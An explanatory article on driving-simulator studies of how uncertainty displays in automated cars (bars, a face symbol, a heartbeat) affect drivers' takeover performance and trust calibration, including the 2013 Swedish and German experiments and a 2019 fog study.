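# Driver trust and takeover behaviour in simulated automated vehicles when the car warns that it is uncertain

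## Automated driving, takeovers and trust: what the experiments measure

An automated car drives itself for part of a journey and a person drives the rest, and the handover between them is a weak point. The car's sensors and software work better in some conditions than in others, and the driver often cannot tell which. Snow can cover the lane markings that a camera follows, and fog shortens the distance at which a sensor can detect a stopped vehicle. Researchers have therefore used driving simulators to find out what happens when the car warns its driver that current conditions may cause it to make mistakes.

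Experiments have mostly looked for effects on safety and trust. The safety experiments test whether drivers who are told the car is uncertain take back control sooner and with more room to spare, as they did in an early experiment from 2013. The results on trust conflict, partly because experimenters have used the word for different measurements.

### Who is driving

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (the person does everything) to 5. Most of the experiments concern levels 2 and 3.

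In partial automation (Level 2), the car steers and controls its speed. The driver must still watch the road all the time and be ready to intervene at once (Tang, Lu and You, 2026, *From Initial to Situational Automation Trust*). In conditional automation (Level 3), the car drives itself under set conditions, such as on a motorway in fair weather. The driver may look away but must take over when the car signals. At Level 4, the car does all the driving within its permitted area or conditions, and the person is in effect a passenger.

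The level of automation determines what counts as good driver behaviour. Drivers who watch a film are neglecting their job at Level 2 but using the car as its makers intended at Level 3.

### One takeover, step by step

In a typical Level 3 experiment, the participant sits in a simulator, which may be a complete car body in front of projection screens or just a desk with a monitor, a steering wheel and pedals. After some practice, the participant switches on the automation and turns to a non-driving task. In *How Can I Trust You?*, an experiment published in December 2025, the task was watching YouTube videos on a 10.1-inch tablet.

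Some minutes later the simulated car comes up behind something it cannot handle, such as a broken-down vehicle in its lane. A chime sounds and a symbol lights up. This is the takeover request, the signal for the driver to resume driving. The driver looks up, puts the tablet down, finds the wheel and pedals, and has to rebuild situation awareness, which means perceiving what is around the car, understanding it and foreseeing what will happen next. For example, the driver has to work out whether the next lane is free and whether the vehicle ahead is moving. The takeover time is the interval between the takeover request and the driver's first braking or steering input.

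Takeover time is easy to record but can mislead, because the software registers the first touch of the brake whether or not the driver has understood the scene. A quick takeover can still be a bad one, so experimenters also record what happens next, such as how hard the driver brakes, whether the car leaves its lane, and how close it comes to the obstacle.

Designers can add signals to this sequence at several points. An uncertainty display is any signal (a symbol, bars, a light, vibration, a voice) that indicates how uncertain the automation is, and it can run throughout the drive. A preparatory alert comes before any takeover request and prompts the driver to watch the road or get ready. In a silent failure, the automation makes an error without warning, and the driver has to notice it. Because there is no takeover request, experimenters measure takeover time from the triggering event,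 such as the obstacle coming into view. These times are not directly comparable with those measured from a takeover request.

### How close the driver came to a crash

Time to collision is the gap to an obstacle divided by the closing speed, the rate at which the gap shrinks. At 70 mph a car covers 31.3 metres a second. If a stopped car stands 219 m ahead, then

219 m ÷ 31.3 m/s = 7.0 s.

If the driver takes 2 s to react and the car holds its speed, the car covers 62.6 m of that gap, leaving about 156 m, or 5.0 s. If the vehicle ahead were moving at 50 mph instead of standing still, the closing speed would be only 8.9 m/s, and the car would take more than 24 s to close the same 219 m gap.

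Experimenters usually report the minimum time to collision during the takeover. Suppose the driver who reacted after 2 s then brakes steadily at 4 m/s². The car stops with 34 m to spare. Time to collision falls to a minimum of about 4.1 s partway through the braking, then rises because the closing speed is now falling proportionally faster than the gap. A driver who reacts after 4 s has only 94 m left and must brake harder. At 6 m/s², the car stops with 12 m to spare, and the minimum time to collision is about 2.0 s. A count of collisions would treat the two drivers as equal because neither crashed, but the second driver's minimum time to collision was about half the first's.

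The second driver would probably have hit the obstacle on snow, where a car cannot brake at close to 6 m/s². Two seconds matter most in the same weather that makes the automation uncertain.

### Whose uncertainty

Situational uncertainty is doubt about whether the automation can handle current conditions, such as snow, fog or unclear traffic. It rises when the car enters a fog bank and falls when the car leaves it, even though every part of the car is working properly.

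A component fault, such as a broken camera connection, persists in any weather, so it is sensible to stop relying on the camera until someone repairs it. A driver who mistakes a fog warning for a fault may stop relying on a car that would drive perfectly well ten minutes later.

Drivers can also be uncertain about what the car will do next, what an amber symbol means, or whether to step in. This uncertainty doesn't necessarily rise and fall with the car's. A driver with no information can feel quite sure while the automation is close to its limit. A display that accurately shows the car's uncertainty might make the driver more certain, because they now know they have to watch, or less certain, because they know something is wrong but not what. Asking participants "how uncertain were you?" therefore does not measure situational uncertainty.

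### What trust is

Most of this research takes its definition of trust from a review, *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004). The review defines trust as the attitude that an agent, either human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable.

The word "attitude" is deliberate, because earlier writers had treated trust as a belief, an intention or an act. Lee and See put these in a sequence borrowed from social psychology, in which beliefs about the automation shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude, and reliance is the behaviour, meaning whether the driver leaves the automation on, looks away or intervenes.

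Factors other than trust affect the later steps, so reliance can differ from trust. Lee and See describe operators who trust the automation and intend to use it but have no time to engage it, and others for whom engaging it is not worth the effort. Workload and self-confidence also affect reliance. A driver who has little confidence in the car but even less in her own driving in snow may leave the automation on.

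How much trust is right depends on the machine, and Lee and See describe the fit between them in three ways.

- **Calibration** is the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do. Trust above that level is overtrust, and trust below it is distrust.
- **Resolution** is how finely trust separates different levels of capability. With poor resolution, a large change in what the car can do produces only a small change in trust.
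- **Specificity** is how closely trust attaches to a particular function or a particular moment. A driver with high functional specificity may trust the speed control and doubt the steering. With high temporal specificity, trust follows capability as it changes from one moment to the next.

In the driving experiments, calibrated trust means trust that matches what the automation can do in the current situation. Suppose a car copes with nearly everything in clear weather but only about half of what it meets in fog. A driver who trusts it moderately in both conditions has about the right level of trust on average, but too little in clear weather and too much in fog. This trust lacks resolution, because it doesn't distinguish between the two levels of capability, and temporal specificity, because it doesn't change when the weather does. A warning tied to the weather could supply both.

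### Why a fall in trust can be good news

Poor calibration leads to two kinds of error, for which Lee and See take over a pair of terms from Parasuraman and Riley. Misuse is relying on automation where it is not up to the task. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, for instance, failed to step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Disuse is rejecting automation that would have done the job, as some paper-mill operators did with their new automated controllers. For a driver, the combinations look like this:

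| | Automation can handle the situation | Automation cannot handle the situation |
|---|---|---|
| **High trust** | Appropriate use: the driver lets the car drive | Misuse: the driver lets the car drive and may miss its error |
| **Low trust** | Disuse: the driver takes over needlessly or never switches the system on | Appropriate caution: the driver watches closely or takes over |

A warning that lowers trust can make the driver's reliance on the car more or less appropriate. In fog too thick for the car to see through, the driver moves from misuse to appropriate caution, and the warning has worked. On a clear road, the same drop moves the driver from appropriate use to disuse, though the trust rating could be identical. To judge the drop, experimenters need to know what the car could do at that moment and whether trust recovered once conditions improved. They can't learn either from a single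 average collected at the end of the drive.

Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023), in *Trust in automated vehicles*, rightly object that some researchers still aim for as much trust as possible, whatever the technology. The table is still a simplification, because it assumes that people act on their trust and ignores degrees of reliance. The driver of a Level 2 car can leave the automation on and still watch the road intently, as they are supposed to.

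### Where trust comes from

The trust drivers report in a car reflects more than their most recent experience with it. In 2015, Hoff and Bashir proposed a widely used model of trust with three layers, which Walker and colleagues apply to driving. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation. It exists before any contact with the system and varies with factors such as age, culture and personality. Situational trust is a person's trust in a specific situation at a given time, and it depends on the weather, the road, the manoeuvre and the person's self-confidence. Learned trust comes from knowledge of the system, at first from manuals, media and acquaintances (initial learned trust) and later from using it (dynamic learned trust).

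Walker and colleagues find the distinction between situational and learned trust unclear, and say that researchers have confused the literature by using the terms interchangeably. They prefer to separate expectations, which form before use, from calibration, which happens during use. In studies of uncertainty displays, the timing of the trust measurement matters. A rating given in fog tends to reflect the situation, while a questionnaire after the drive tends to reflect the driver's overall judgement of the car. A display could reasonably lower the first and raise the second, because a driver may trust the car less in the fog but appreciate the warning.

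### How experimenters measure trust

Nobody can observe trust directly. Experimenters either ask people about it or infer it from what they do.

The quickest way to measure trust is with a single question. In *How Can I Trust You?*, participants heard "How much do you trust the system at the moment?" over an intercom eight times per drive and answered aloud on a scale from 1 to 7. Asking repeatedly shows how trust changes during the drive, which a long questionnaire cannot do. However, the ratings depend on how each participant understands the word "trust".

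Questionnaires spread that risk over many items. Tang and colleagues used a common 12-item scale. *Under pressure*, a 2023 simulator experiment on cyberattacks and screen failures, used a 19-item scale for dispositional trust, a separate six-item scale for situational trust and two questions written for the study for learned trust. Scores from such different instruments cannot be converted into one another. In September 2025, *Information vs situation* reported that there was still no single consistent theoretical model for measuring the dimensions of trust in automated vehicles.

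Gaze is used as a behavioural measure of trust because people check less on what they trust, so a driver who rarely looks at the road or the instruments presumably trusts the car. By the same logic, some researchers use a driver's absorption in a non-driving task as a proxy for trust. The 2024 editorial *Trust in Automated Vehicles* mentions this proxy as a possible complement to questionnaires. But people also look at things because they are bright, new or badly placed, and all of these may be true of a new uncertainty display.

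The driver's choice to intervene is the measure most closely tied to safety. In 2016 researchers at Stanford University tested it with what they called the trust fall, after the exercise in which one person falls backwards into a colleague's arms. Forty-two drivers aged 18 to 74 first went through several situations in a full-vehicle simulator and learned what the car could and could not do. Then another car cut in sharply in front of them. The automation would avoid the collision on its own, so doing nothing meant trusting the car. Thirty of the 42 intervened.

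The researchers also asked drivers afterwards what they had expected the car to do. Of the 17 who said they had expected it to cope, 15 had intervened, while 10 of the 25 who said they had expected to have to take over had done nothing. Some of this mismatch may have arisen because drivers answered after seeing how the episode ended. Reflex probably accounts for some of it too, since drivers react to a car swerving in front of them before they think about whether the automation can cope.

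### When the measures disagree

The January 2026 experiment by Tang and colleagues used several of these measures together. The participants were 30 male students aged 18 to 26, none of whom had used driver assistance before. On a desktop simulator, they drove on a motorway and braked for obstacles in three conditions, always in the order Level 4, manual driving, Level 2. Each condition had 20 trials. In each automated condition, five of the 20 trials contained a real hazard that the automation failed to handle.

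Each man filled in the trust questionnaire before driving. The researchers then calculated how much he changed between Level 4 and Level 2 on three measures: his reaction time, the share of his gaze that went to the instruments, and his sensitivity, meaning how well his braking separated real hazards from harmless trials. The correlations between questionnaire trust and the three changes were 0.01, −0.03 and −0.10. The three changes were also nearly unrelated to one another, with all correlations between −0.14 and 0.14. If the questionnaire and the three changes all reflected a single quantity called trust, they should have been correlated.

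This is decent evidence that the measures are not interchangeable, but weaker evidence that they are unrelated. With 30 people, a calculated correlation of zero is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.36 to 0.36. Five hazards per condition give only a rough estimate of each person's sensitivity. The questionnaire measured expectations before the drive, while the other measures recorded behaviour during it, so some of the mismatch may be due to timing.

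In the result that Tang and colleagues stress most, men who scored higher on trust in other people reported less trust in the automation, yet lost more time at Level 2 compared with manual driving, about 0.6 s more for each standard deviation on the scale. The researchers call these drivers "wary but complacent" and suggest that they treated the car as a teammate and let their effort slacken, but the experiment did not measure whether anybody thought of the car that way. The finding is a correlation from an exploratory analysis and explains 15 per cent of the variation. It seems too weak a basis for designing a warning system until somebody repeats the result with more people, including women.

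The men spent 32 per cent of their viewing time on the instrument area at Level 2 and 7 per cent at Level 4. The researchers acknowledge that the position of the display may explain part of this difference, because information about the automation appeared on a tablet beside the instruments at Level 2 and on the windscreen at Level 4. The difference is therefore not clear evidence that the men trusted the Level 4 system more. Sensitivity to hazards was also higher at Level 2 than at Level 4 (0.81 against 0.28, where zero means no discrimination). The researchers did not calculate it for manual driving, so the figure cannot show that people spot hazards better with partial automation than when driving themselves.

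A questionnaire can even misidentify which operators are more likely to miss an automated system's failures. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4 per cent of its failures in one condition, while those who scored low detected only 18.7 per cent.

### What a simulator leaves out

Danger is the largest omission from simulator experiments. Under Lee and See's definition, trust requires vulnerability, and a person in a simulator has very little of it, since the worst outcome of a missed takeover is a simulated crash. Some experimenters offer a prize for the non-driving task and cancel it after a crash, which gives people something to lose, but far less than in a real crash. It is unclear which way the lack of danger biases the results. People may leave the automation on longer than they would if they could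 be hurt, or they may intervene more readily because they know the scene is a test.

Missed hazards are also unrealistically frequent. In Tang and colleagues' Level 2 and Level 4 conditions, a quarter of all trials contained a hazard that the automation missed. A driver on a real motorway might go months without one, and would not be as attentive then as ten minutes after the last hazard.

Sessions are also short. Walker and colleagues describe a road experiment in which 15 people used adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance to the car ahead, on ten drives over two months. Trust rose steeply after the first drive and levelled off after the fifth. An experiment that lasts one afternoon therefore measures trust while it is still changing, and a difference between two displays on the first day may disappear by the second week. Simulators also make some people ill. In *Under pressure*,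 one of 38 volunteers withdrew with simulator sickness. The loss is small, but it excludes people who react badly to the equipment, and they may be atypical in other ways.

Simulated fog hides the road from the participant but does not impair any sensor, because the experimenter scripts in advance when the automation will fail and what the display will show. The displayed uncertainty is therefore as accurate as the experimenter wants. A real car would have to estimate its uncertainty from imperfect data, and its estimates would sometimes be wrong.

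These problems affect comparisons between groups less than they affect absolute figures. If two groups drive the same simulator through the same fog and only one has a display, neither group is in real danger, so a difference in their takeover times is still some evidence of the display's effect. A finding that drivers "need 2 seconds" to take over is much less likely to hold on real roads.

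## Two 2013 experiments that agreed on safety and disagreed on trust

In 2013 two research groups, one in Sweden and one in Germany, each published a simulator experiment in which some drivers had a display showing when the automation was uncertain and others did not. In both experiments, drivers with the display handled takeovers better. They trusted the car less than the other drivers did in the Swedish experiment, but more in the German one. Both research groups interpreted their trust result as favourable to the display.

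### Seven bars in the snow

Helldin, Falkman, Riveiro and Davidsson (2013), in *Presenting System Uncertainty in Automotive UIs for Supporting Trust Calibration in Autonomous Driving*, divided 59 Swedish drivers into two groups and had them ride through snow in a simulated automated car. For one group, the digital instrument panel showed the car's current ability to drive itself on a row of seven bars, one for each level. The control group had no bars.

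On average, the informed drivers took control faster when they needed to. They also spent more time looking away from the road ahead. Helldin and colleagues concluded that the bars let people do more besides driving without making the drive less safe. The informed drivers rated their trust in the automation lower than the control group did.

The gaze and trust results seem to conflict. Some researchers treat looking away from the road as a sign of trust, but the informed drivers looked away more and reported trusting the car less. This is probably because the bars gave them another way to tell whether they needed to watch. Instead of repeatedly checking the road to judge whether the car was driving well enough, they could glance at the panel, see that the car was well within its limits and go back to a film, even if they trusted it less overall.

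Some invented figures show how a driver can look away more and still be watching when it counts. Suppose a driver without bars watches the road 60 per cent of the time throughout. A driver with bars watches 45 per cent of the time while the car is confident, which is four fifths of the drive, and 90 per cent of the time during the remaining fifth. Her average is

0.8 × 45% + 0.2 × 90% = 54%.

She watches the road for less of the whole drive than the other driver does, but for far more of the difficult fifth. Her total for the whole drive could be the same as that of a driver who looks away more at every point, including the dangerous ones. The faster takeovers suggest that the informed drivers were more like her.

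The measurements weaken the result somewhat. The time drivers spent looking away from the road includes time spent looking at the bars, so not all of it was gained for other activities. The speed of a takeover also doesn't show how well the driver carried it out.

Helldin went on to study similar displays in several fields for her doctoral thesis, *Transparency for future semi-automated systems*. She found overall that showing operators how a system reasons and performs can improve their performance and trust calibration, but may also increase their workload and slow their decisions. Decisions can take longer when operators have to read and weigh the extra information at the moment of deciding. Drivers in the snow could take over faster because the bars had been on view beforehand, so they could do some of that thinking in advance.

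### An uncertain face on the instrument panel

The German experiment used a much simpler display. Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013), in *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, tested a symbol in the instrument panel, a schematic face with an uncertain expression, which appeared in unclear situations. One group of drivers had the symbol and the other had no uncertainty information. Every driver experienced the automation at both a high and a low level of reliability, and worked on non-driving tasks during the drive.

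The researchers called their system "highly automated", a term from the German classification of the time that corresponds roughly to Level 3. But the automation sometimes failed, and drivers had to cooperate with it to drive safely. They therefore had more reason to watch the road than they would have in a Level 3 car that always alerted them in time to take over.

The main safety measure was time to collision when the automation failed. Drivers who had the symbol kept a longer time to collision than those without it. Beller and colleagues established this partly with quantile regression. This method estimates how a display changes a chosen point in the distribution, such as the value that the worst 10 per cent of takeovers fall below, rather than the average that ordinary regression estimates.

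Crashes come from the worst takeovers, so the average time to collision can be a poor guide to how many crashes a display prevents. A display might add half a second for drivers who already had five seconds and nothing for those who had one. The average would improve, but the number of crashes would hardly change. A display that helped only the drivers with one second would prevent many crashes while barely changing the average.

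The researchers also used multilevel modelling, which accounts for measurements from the same driver being more alike than measurements from different drivers. Without this adjustment, ten takeovers by one unusually alert driver would count as ten independent pieces of evidence.

Informed drivers also showed better situation awareness and knew more about the automation's fallibility. They gave the automation higher trust ratings and accepted it more readily. The experiment gave the symbol to only one group, so it can show that the symbol raised both understanding and trust. Beller and colleagues attribute the higher trust to the better understanding, but the experiment can't establish that link, since drivers might simply have liked the symbol.

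Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2018) reverse this result in *Augmented Reality Displays for Communicating Uncertainty Information in Automated Driving*. They write that minimum time to collision was "significantly lower" for the drivers who had the uncertainty information, which would mean that the symbol brought them closer to a crash. The original paper reports an increase. The reversal is almost certainly a wording error, because their previous sentence cites the same experiment as evidence that uncertainty information improves safety after a takeover.

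### What the agreement on safety is worth

| | Helldin and colleagues (2013) | Beller and colleagues (2013) |
|---|---|---|
| **Display** | Seven bars showing the car's ability to drive itself | Uncertain face |
| **When it was visible** | Continuously | In unclear situations |
| **Conditions** | Snow | High and low automation reliability, both experienced by every driver |
| **Comparison** | Separate group without bars | Separate group without the symbol |
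| **Safety result for informed drivers** | Took control faster when needed | Longer time to collision when the automation failed |
| **Attention** | Looked away from the road more | Better situation awareness |
| **Trust, compared with the control group** | Lower | Higher |

One safety result concerns how quickly drivers acted and the other how much room they had left, but the two support each other. A driver who reacts sooner usually has more room, and the longer time to collision in the German experiment makes it less likely that informed drivers were just grabbing the wheel in a hurry.

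The attention results are also more compatible than they appear in the table. According to Kunze and colleagues, performance on the non-driving task indicated that Beller's informed drivers turned more of their attention to the road in critical situations. The Swedish drivers looked away from the road more over the drive. We would expect both patterns if drivers used the display to decide when to watch the road.

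Both displays sat in the instrument panel. Kunze and colleagues point out that drivers must then switch between the road, the panel and the non-driving task, and may miss something critical. A driver absorbed in a tablet may not see the uncertain face. The safety gains therefore depended on drivers checking the panel at least occasionally without a reminder.

### From "trusted less" to "better calibrated"

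Helldin and colleagues interpreted the lower trust of their informed drivers as a sign of better calibration. This interpretation is natural given the snow and the faster takeovers, but inferring better calibration from the trust ratings requires four premises.

1. *The informed drivers trusted the car less.* This is what the ratings show, and it is the only premise that the experiment tested directly. With about 30 people in each group, the difference between two average ratings is uncertain by roughly half a standard deviation in either direction, so its size is much less secure than its sign.

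2. *The uninformed drivers trusted the car too much.* If their trust already matched what the car could do, anything that lowered it made calibration worse. Their slower takeovers are a hint of overtrust, but only a hint. A driver who trusts the car exactly as much as it deserves may still be slow to react if nothing tells him when to look up.

3. *The bars did not lower trust too far.* A display that is always visible in bad weather might make people doubt a car that is coping quite well. The drivers would then have swapped one error for the other, and their ratings would still be lower than those of the control group.

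4. *A trust rating can be compared with the car's ability.* Somebody has to decide what rating a given level of ability deserves. It is not obvious whether a car that handles 90 per cent of snowy stretches unaided deserves a 6 out of 7 or a 3. For a driver who is watching the road, 90 per cent may be quite useful. For one who is asleep it is alarming.

A little algebra shows how much depends on the unmeasured part. Let *C* be the rating that would match the car's ability, *T*<sub>u</sub> the average rating from uninformed drivers and *T*<sub>i</sub> the lower average from informed drivers. If *C* is below both averages, the informed group is closer to it. If *C* is above both, the uninformed group is closer. If *C* lies between them, the informed group is closer only when

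*C* − *T*<sub>i</sub> < *T*<sub>u</sub> − *C*, which means *C* < (*T*<sub>i</sub> + *T*<sub>u</sub>) / 2.

So lower trust is better calibrated on average only if the right rating is below the midpoint between the two groups' average ratings. Suppose the uninformed drivers averaged 5 and the informed drivers 4. If the right rating was 3, the informed drivers were off by one point and the uninformed drivers by two, and Helldin and colleagues were right. If it was 4.8, the informed drivers were off by 0.8 and the uninformed drivers by 0.2, and the bars made calibration worse. The takeover times and trust ratings could be identical in both cases.

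To determine which case applied, the researchers would have needed an independent measure of the automation's reliability. The Swedish experiment compared one group's trust with the other's, which doesn't provide that measure. The bars can't provide it either, because they were the information being tested. If the display had understated the car's ability, believing it would have made drivers' trust less well calibrated.

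Better calibrated trust is still a plausible explanation for the results in the snow. The experiment gives direct evidence about reliance, which is arguably what a safety engineer cares about most, because informed drivers looked away more and still took over faster. But reliance can improve without trust becoming better calibrated. A driver might see the number of bars fall and reach for the wheel, as he would at a chime, without changing his opinion of the car.

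In a simulator, researchers can get an independent measure fairly easily because they decide how often the automation errs. *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) used this approach with videos. Participants first watched ten videos meant to leave them either overtrusting or undertrusting. They then rated their trust while the experimenters varied the system's accuracy across three set levels. Since the experimenters knew the accuracy behind each rating, they could check whether people trusted a more accurate system more, although this doesn't settle which rating a given accuracy deserves.

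Average trust ratings can also hide poor calibration. If a car deserves a 5, and half the drivers rate it 3 while half rate it 7, the average is correct even though every driver is off by two points. Calibration is a property of individual drivers, so each driver's rating has to be compared with the rating the car deserves before averaging.

The same objections apply to the German result, with the direction reversed. Higher trust improves calibration only if the right rating lies above the midpoint between the groups. Beller and colleagues were better placed to examine this because they set the automation's reliability themselves and each driver experienced two levels of it. If the symbol widened the difference between a driver's trust at high and at low reliability, it improved what Lee and See call resolution, but a higher overall rating doesn't show whether it did.

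### Why the trust results might differ

The two experiments used different displays, drives and drivers, and neither tested one of these differences while holding the others constant. Comparing them therefore cannot show why their findings on trust disagreed. All the explanations below are conjectures, though some have more evidence than others.

The bars were always visible, and in snow they may have reminded drivers of the car's limits for much of the journey. The face appeared only in unclear situations, so drivers could take its absence as a sign that the car was less likely to fail. Suppose that a car fails in 10 of 100 situations, and that the symbol appears in 25 of them, including 9 of the 10 failures. A driver without the symbol faces a 10 per cent risk in every situation. A driver with it faces a 36 per cent risk when it appears (9 in 25) and a risk of about 1.3 per cent when it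 does not (1 in 75). In those 75 situations she has good reason to trust the car more than the driver without the symbol does, and if those are the situations she remembers, she will give a higher trust rating.

Bars can also reassure drivers by showing that the car is at the top of its range, which weakens this argument. Whether they did so in the snow depends on how many were lit and for how long. Unlike the bars, the face also had human-like features, which Hoff and Bashir's review lists among the design choices that affect trust, so it might have made the car more likeable regardless of what it showed about reliability.

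A fair test would present the same uncertainty to two groups on the same drive, as bars to one and as a symbol to the other. The Swedish researchers Falkman, Riveiro and Davidsson were involved in *WP5*, a University of Skövde project on assisted driving. One of its research questions was how different presentations of uncertainty affect drivers' attitudes.

Drivers may also have understood the two displays differently. When Kunze and colleagues piloted their display study, participants struggled with the ideas of system uncertainty and reliability, and the researchers asked about urgency instead. If some of the Swedish drivers thought a low number of bars meant the car was faulty, that alone could have lowered their ratings.

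The difference in trust may partly reflect how often each display proved right. A warning that comes before a failure shows drivers that the display is useful, while a warning followed by uneventful driving may look like a mistake. The German drivers experienced failures of the automation, so they had a chance to see that the symbol was right. If the Swedish car mostly kept going while few bars were lit, the bars would have seemed too pessimistic.

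The effect of this on trust in the car is harder to predict than its effect on trust in the display. A driver who sees a warning come true learns that the warnings are good but also that the car fails, whereas a false warning shows that the display is poor when the car has just performed well. So this explanation works only if drivers' opinion of the display affects their opinion of the automation. Testing it would mean changing how often the warnings came true while leaving the car's driving unchanged. Beller and colleagues instead changed the car's reliability, although this may also have altered how often the symbol preceded a failure.

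Both trust results are differences between groups, so "higher" trust doesn't have to mean that anyone's trust rose. Suppose every driver starts with a trust rating of 5. The automation then fails without warning for the uninformed drivers, and their trust drops to 3. The informed drivers experience the same failure, but the symbol has prepared them for it, so their trust drops only to 4. An experimenter who compares the groups afterwards will report that the display increased trust, even though every driver trusts the car less than at the start.

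The opposite could have happened in the snow. If the car drove well for most of the trip, uninformed drivers saw it handle the snow without apparent difficulty and had little reason to doubt it. Informed drivers saw the same driving but were also shown the car's limits throughout. The explanation of the bars alone would have told them that the car had limits, which uninformed drivers might not have considered.

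Ratings before, during and after the drive would show whether this happened. *The More You Know* (Kraus et al., 2019) tracked trust this way during early use, in two simulator studies that included error-free driving, takeover requests and malfunctions. Neither of the 2013 results shows whether trust rose in one group or fell in the other.

A third experiment from the same year shows how much the comparison group matters. Heesen and Baumann (2013), in *Uncertainty feedback as component in the interaction design for highly automated vehicles*, tested 50 people in a driving simulator and compared uncertainty information with conventional alarms. Heesen was also one of Beller's co-authors. Drivers who received uncertainty information understood more accurately how the system worked and showed what the researchers call "adjusted trust", meaning trust that fits the system better. This could mean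 a rise or a fall in trust, and in any case a driver who has an alarm to rely on is not comparable with one who has nothing.

A driver who thinks the car is bad at driving in snow but good at warning her about it will give a low trust rating if asked about its driving, but may give a high one if asked about the whole system, including the display. Beller and colleagues report that the automation received higher trust ratings with the symbol and that acceptance rose too, which fits the idea that drivers were rating the whole system.

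*Uncertainty on Display* (2025) offers some evidence that people do judge candour this way. It studied pedestrians who met an automated vehicle that could show how confident it was. In interviews, 12 participants said that they would trust a vehicle more if it communicated its uncertainty, and one of them took it as a sign of honesty. Eight said they would trust it less, and four said that their trust would increase only if the displayed confidence was high. Because people reacted to the same disclosure in opposite ways, a modest change in wording or in the mix of participants could plausibly raise or lower average trust. However, pedestrians don't have to take back control of the vehicle, so their answers may not carry over to drivers.

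The wording of individual questions mattered in the 2021 video experiment as well. Participants primed to overtrust and those primed to undertrust differed significantly on the first of six trust questions (p = 0.045), but not on at least four of the others. That result is shaky, since with six questions there is a fair chance that one will cross the usual significance threshold by luck. Still, it shows how a researcher who asked only one question might find an effect that a colleague who asked a different one would miss.

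Trust may also depend on whether drivers can see the reason for the warning. When an uncertain face appears as the traffic becomes confusing, the driver can look up and see why the car is unsure. In *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance*, Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) had participants search pictures of combat scenes for a camouflaged soldier, with advice from an automated aid. Participants who learned why the aid might make mistakes trusted it more and relied on it more, regardless of how reliable it was.

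Snow is also a visible reason, so this can't fully explain the difference between the experiments. Drivers may find it easier to match one symbol to one event than a changing row of bars to an hour of weather. Later, on real roads, messages that named the hazard ahead also raised trust. If reasons do explain the German result, it is less encouraging than it looks, because trust that rises regardless of reliability is not calibrated.

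**Which conditions the rating covered.** The trust results might even come from one and the same effect. The Swedish drivers were in snow, where the car was near its limits. The German drivers experienced the automation at both high and low reliability. A good display should lower trust in poor conditions and raise it in good ones, so an experimenter who samples only poor conditions will see a fall. One who averages over both may see a rise, as in these invented ratings:

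| | High reliability | Low reliability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Without display** | 4.5 | 4.2 | 4.35 |
| **With display** | 6.0 | 3.8 | 4.9 |

Here the display raises average trust by about half a point but lowers it where the automation is weak. The findings of both 2013 experiments on trust and calibration could therefore be correct.

This explanation is appealing because it doesn't depend on a quirk of wording or design, and because it makes a prediction that the others do not. In the German experiment, the symbol should have raised trust when reliability was high, and lowered it or left it unchanged when reliability was low. If it raised trust equally at both levels, the explanation fails, and one based on honesty or likeability becomes more likely. A single overall rating can't distinguish these possibilities. That requires measuring drivers' trust at each level of displayed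 uncertainty, which a later experiment in simulated fog was designed to do.

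## A continuous uncertainty display in fog

*Automation Transparency* (Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, 2019) reports a fog experiment at Loughborough University in England. All the drivers went through the same fog, half with a display that tracked the car's uncertainty and half without one. The researchers asked them how much they trusted the car at several points in a single drive, each with a known level of uncertainty.

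### A heartbeat on the instrument panel

The 34 participants, 14 of them women, were unpaid volunteers aged 19 to 52 from the university's staff and students. Judging by the published scores, each group had 17 people. They sat in a stationary Land Rover cockpit facing three screens. After 30 to 40 minutes of practice, which included emergency manoeuvres and a takeover request, each spent 20 minutes on a two-lane motorway in a Level 3 car that held 70 mph, changed lanes and overtook. Meanwhile, they did a visual search task on a tablet fixed to the centre console, deciding whether each screen contained a blue letter or a letter S.

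Visibility had four levels, from 91 m in the thickest fog to 1,006 m. The researchers chose fog because its droplets scatter the laser pulses that some automated cars use for sensing, and because they expected novices to accept it as a reason for the car to be unsure.

The informed group saw an animated heartbeat on the instrument panel, with the rate beside it as a number. The rate rose in a straight line as visibility fell:

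heart rate = 140 − 90 × (visibility − 91 m) / (1,006 m − 91 m).

The display therefore showed the four fog levels as 50, 80, 110 and 140 beats a minute. Whenever the rate rose, the panel turned red for half a second. The researchers had considered using a face, as in Beller's experiment, but four levels would have needed expressions that differed only slightly, and people find those hard to tell apart.

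Each person faced only one takeover. The researchers argued that several failures in under an hour would be unrealistic and would keep people unnaturally alert. Visibility was good for 40 s and then at its worst for another 40 s, after which the panel flashed, an alarm sounded and the automation immediately switched off. A stopped vehicle was 7 s ahead in the lane, and another car was overtaking on the right at 89 mph, so swerving at once was dangerous. The simulator software did not let drivers take over earlier, so an informed driver worried by the heart rate had to wait for the alarm.

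### Trust that followed the fog

During the drive, the experimenter asked participants to rate, as a percentage, how much they trusted the car to drive safely. In his doctoral thesis, *Enhancing User Experience and Safety in the Context of Automated Driving*, Kunze (2019) reports the average ratings by fog level, along with the number of searches participants completed.

| Visibility | Heart rate shown | Trust, informed | Trust, uninformed | Searches per minute, informed | Searches per minute, uninformed |
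|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,006 m | 50 | 77% | 77% | 24.6 | 28.7 |
| 701 m | 80 | 63% | 72% | 19.6 | 27.8 |
| 396 m | 110 | 43% | 79% | 17.2 | 28.4 |
| 91 m | 140 | no rating | no rating | 14.4 | 27.5 |

Trust followed visibility only in the informed group. For every extra 305 m of visibility, trust rose by about 16 percentage points among informed drivers and by less than one point among the others. This difference between the groups was statistically significant (interaction test, t(236) = 6.795, p < .001).

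The heartbeat display lowered trust in poor conditions but did not raise it in good ones. This result only partly supports the idea that the 2013 experiments disagreed because their ratings covered different conditions. In the clearest conditions, the two groups gave almost identical ratings, unlike Beller's drivers, who reported higher trust with a display. Kunze and colleagues suggest that a heartbeat is not human-like enough to gain people's trust as a face might. In the thesis, Kunze adds that drivers who are reminded of the car's imperfections may give cautious ratings even when it is performing well.

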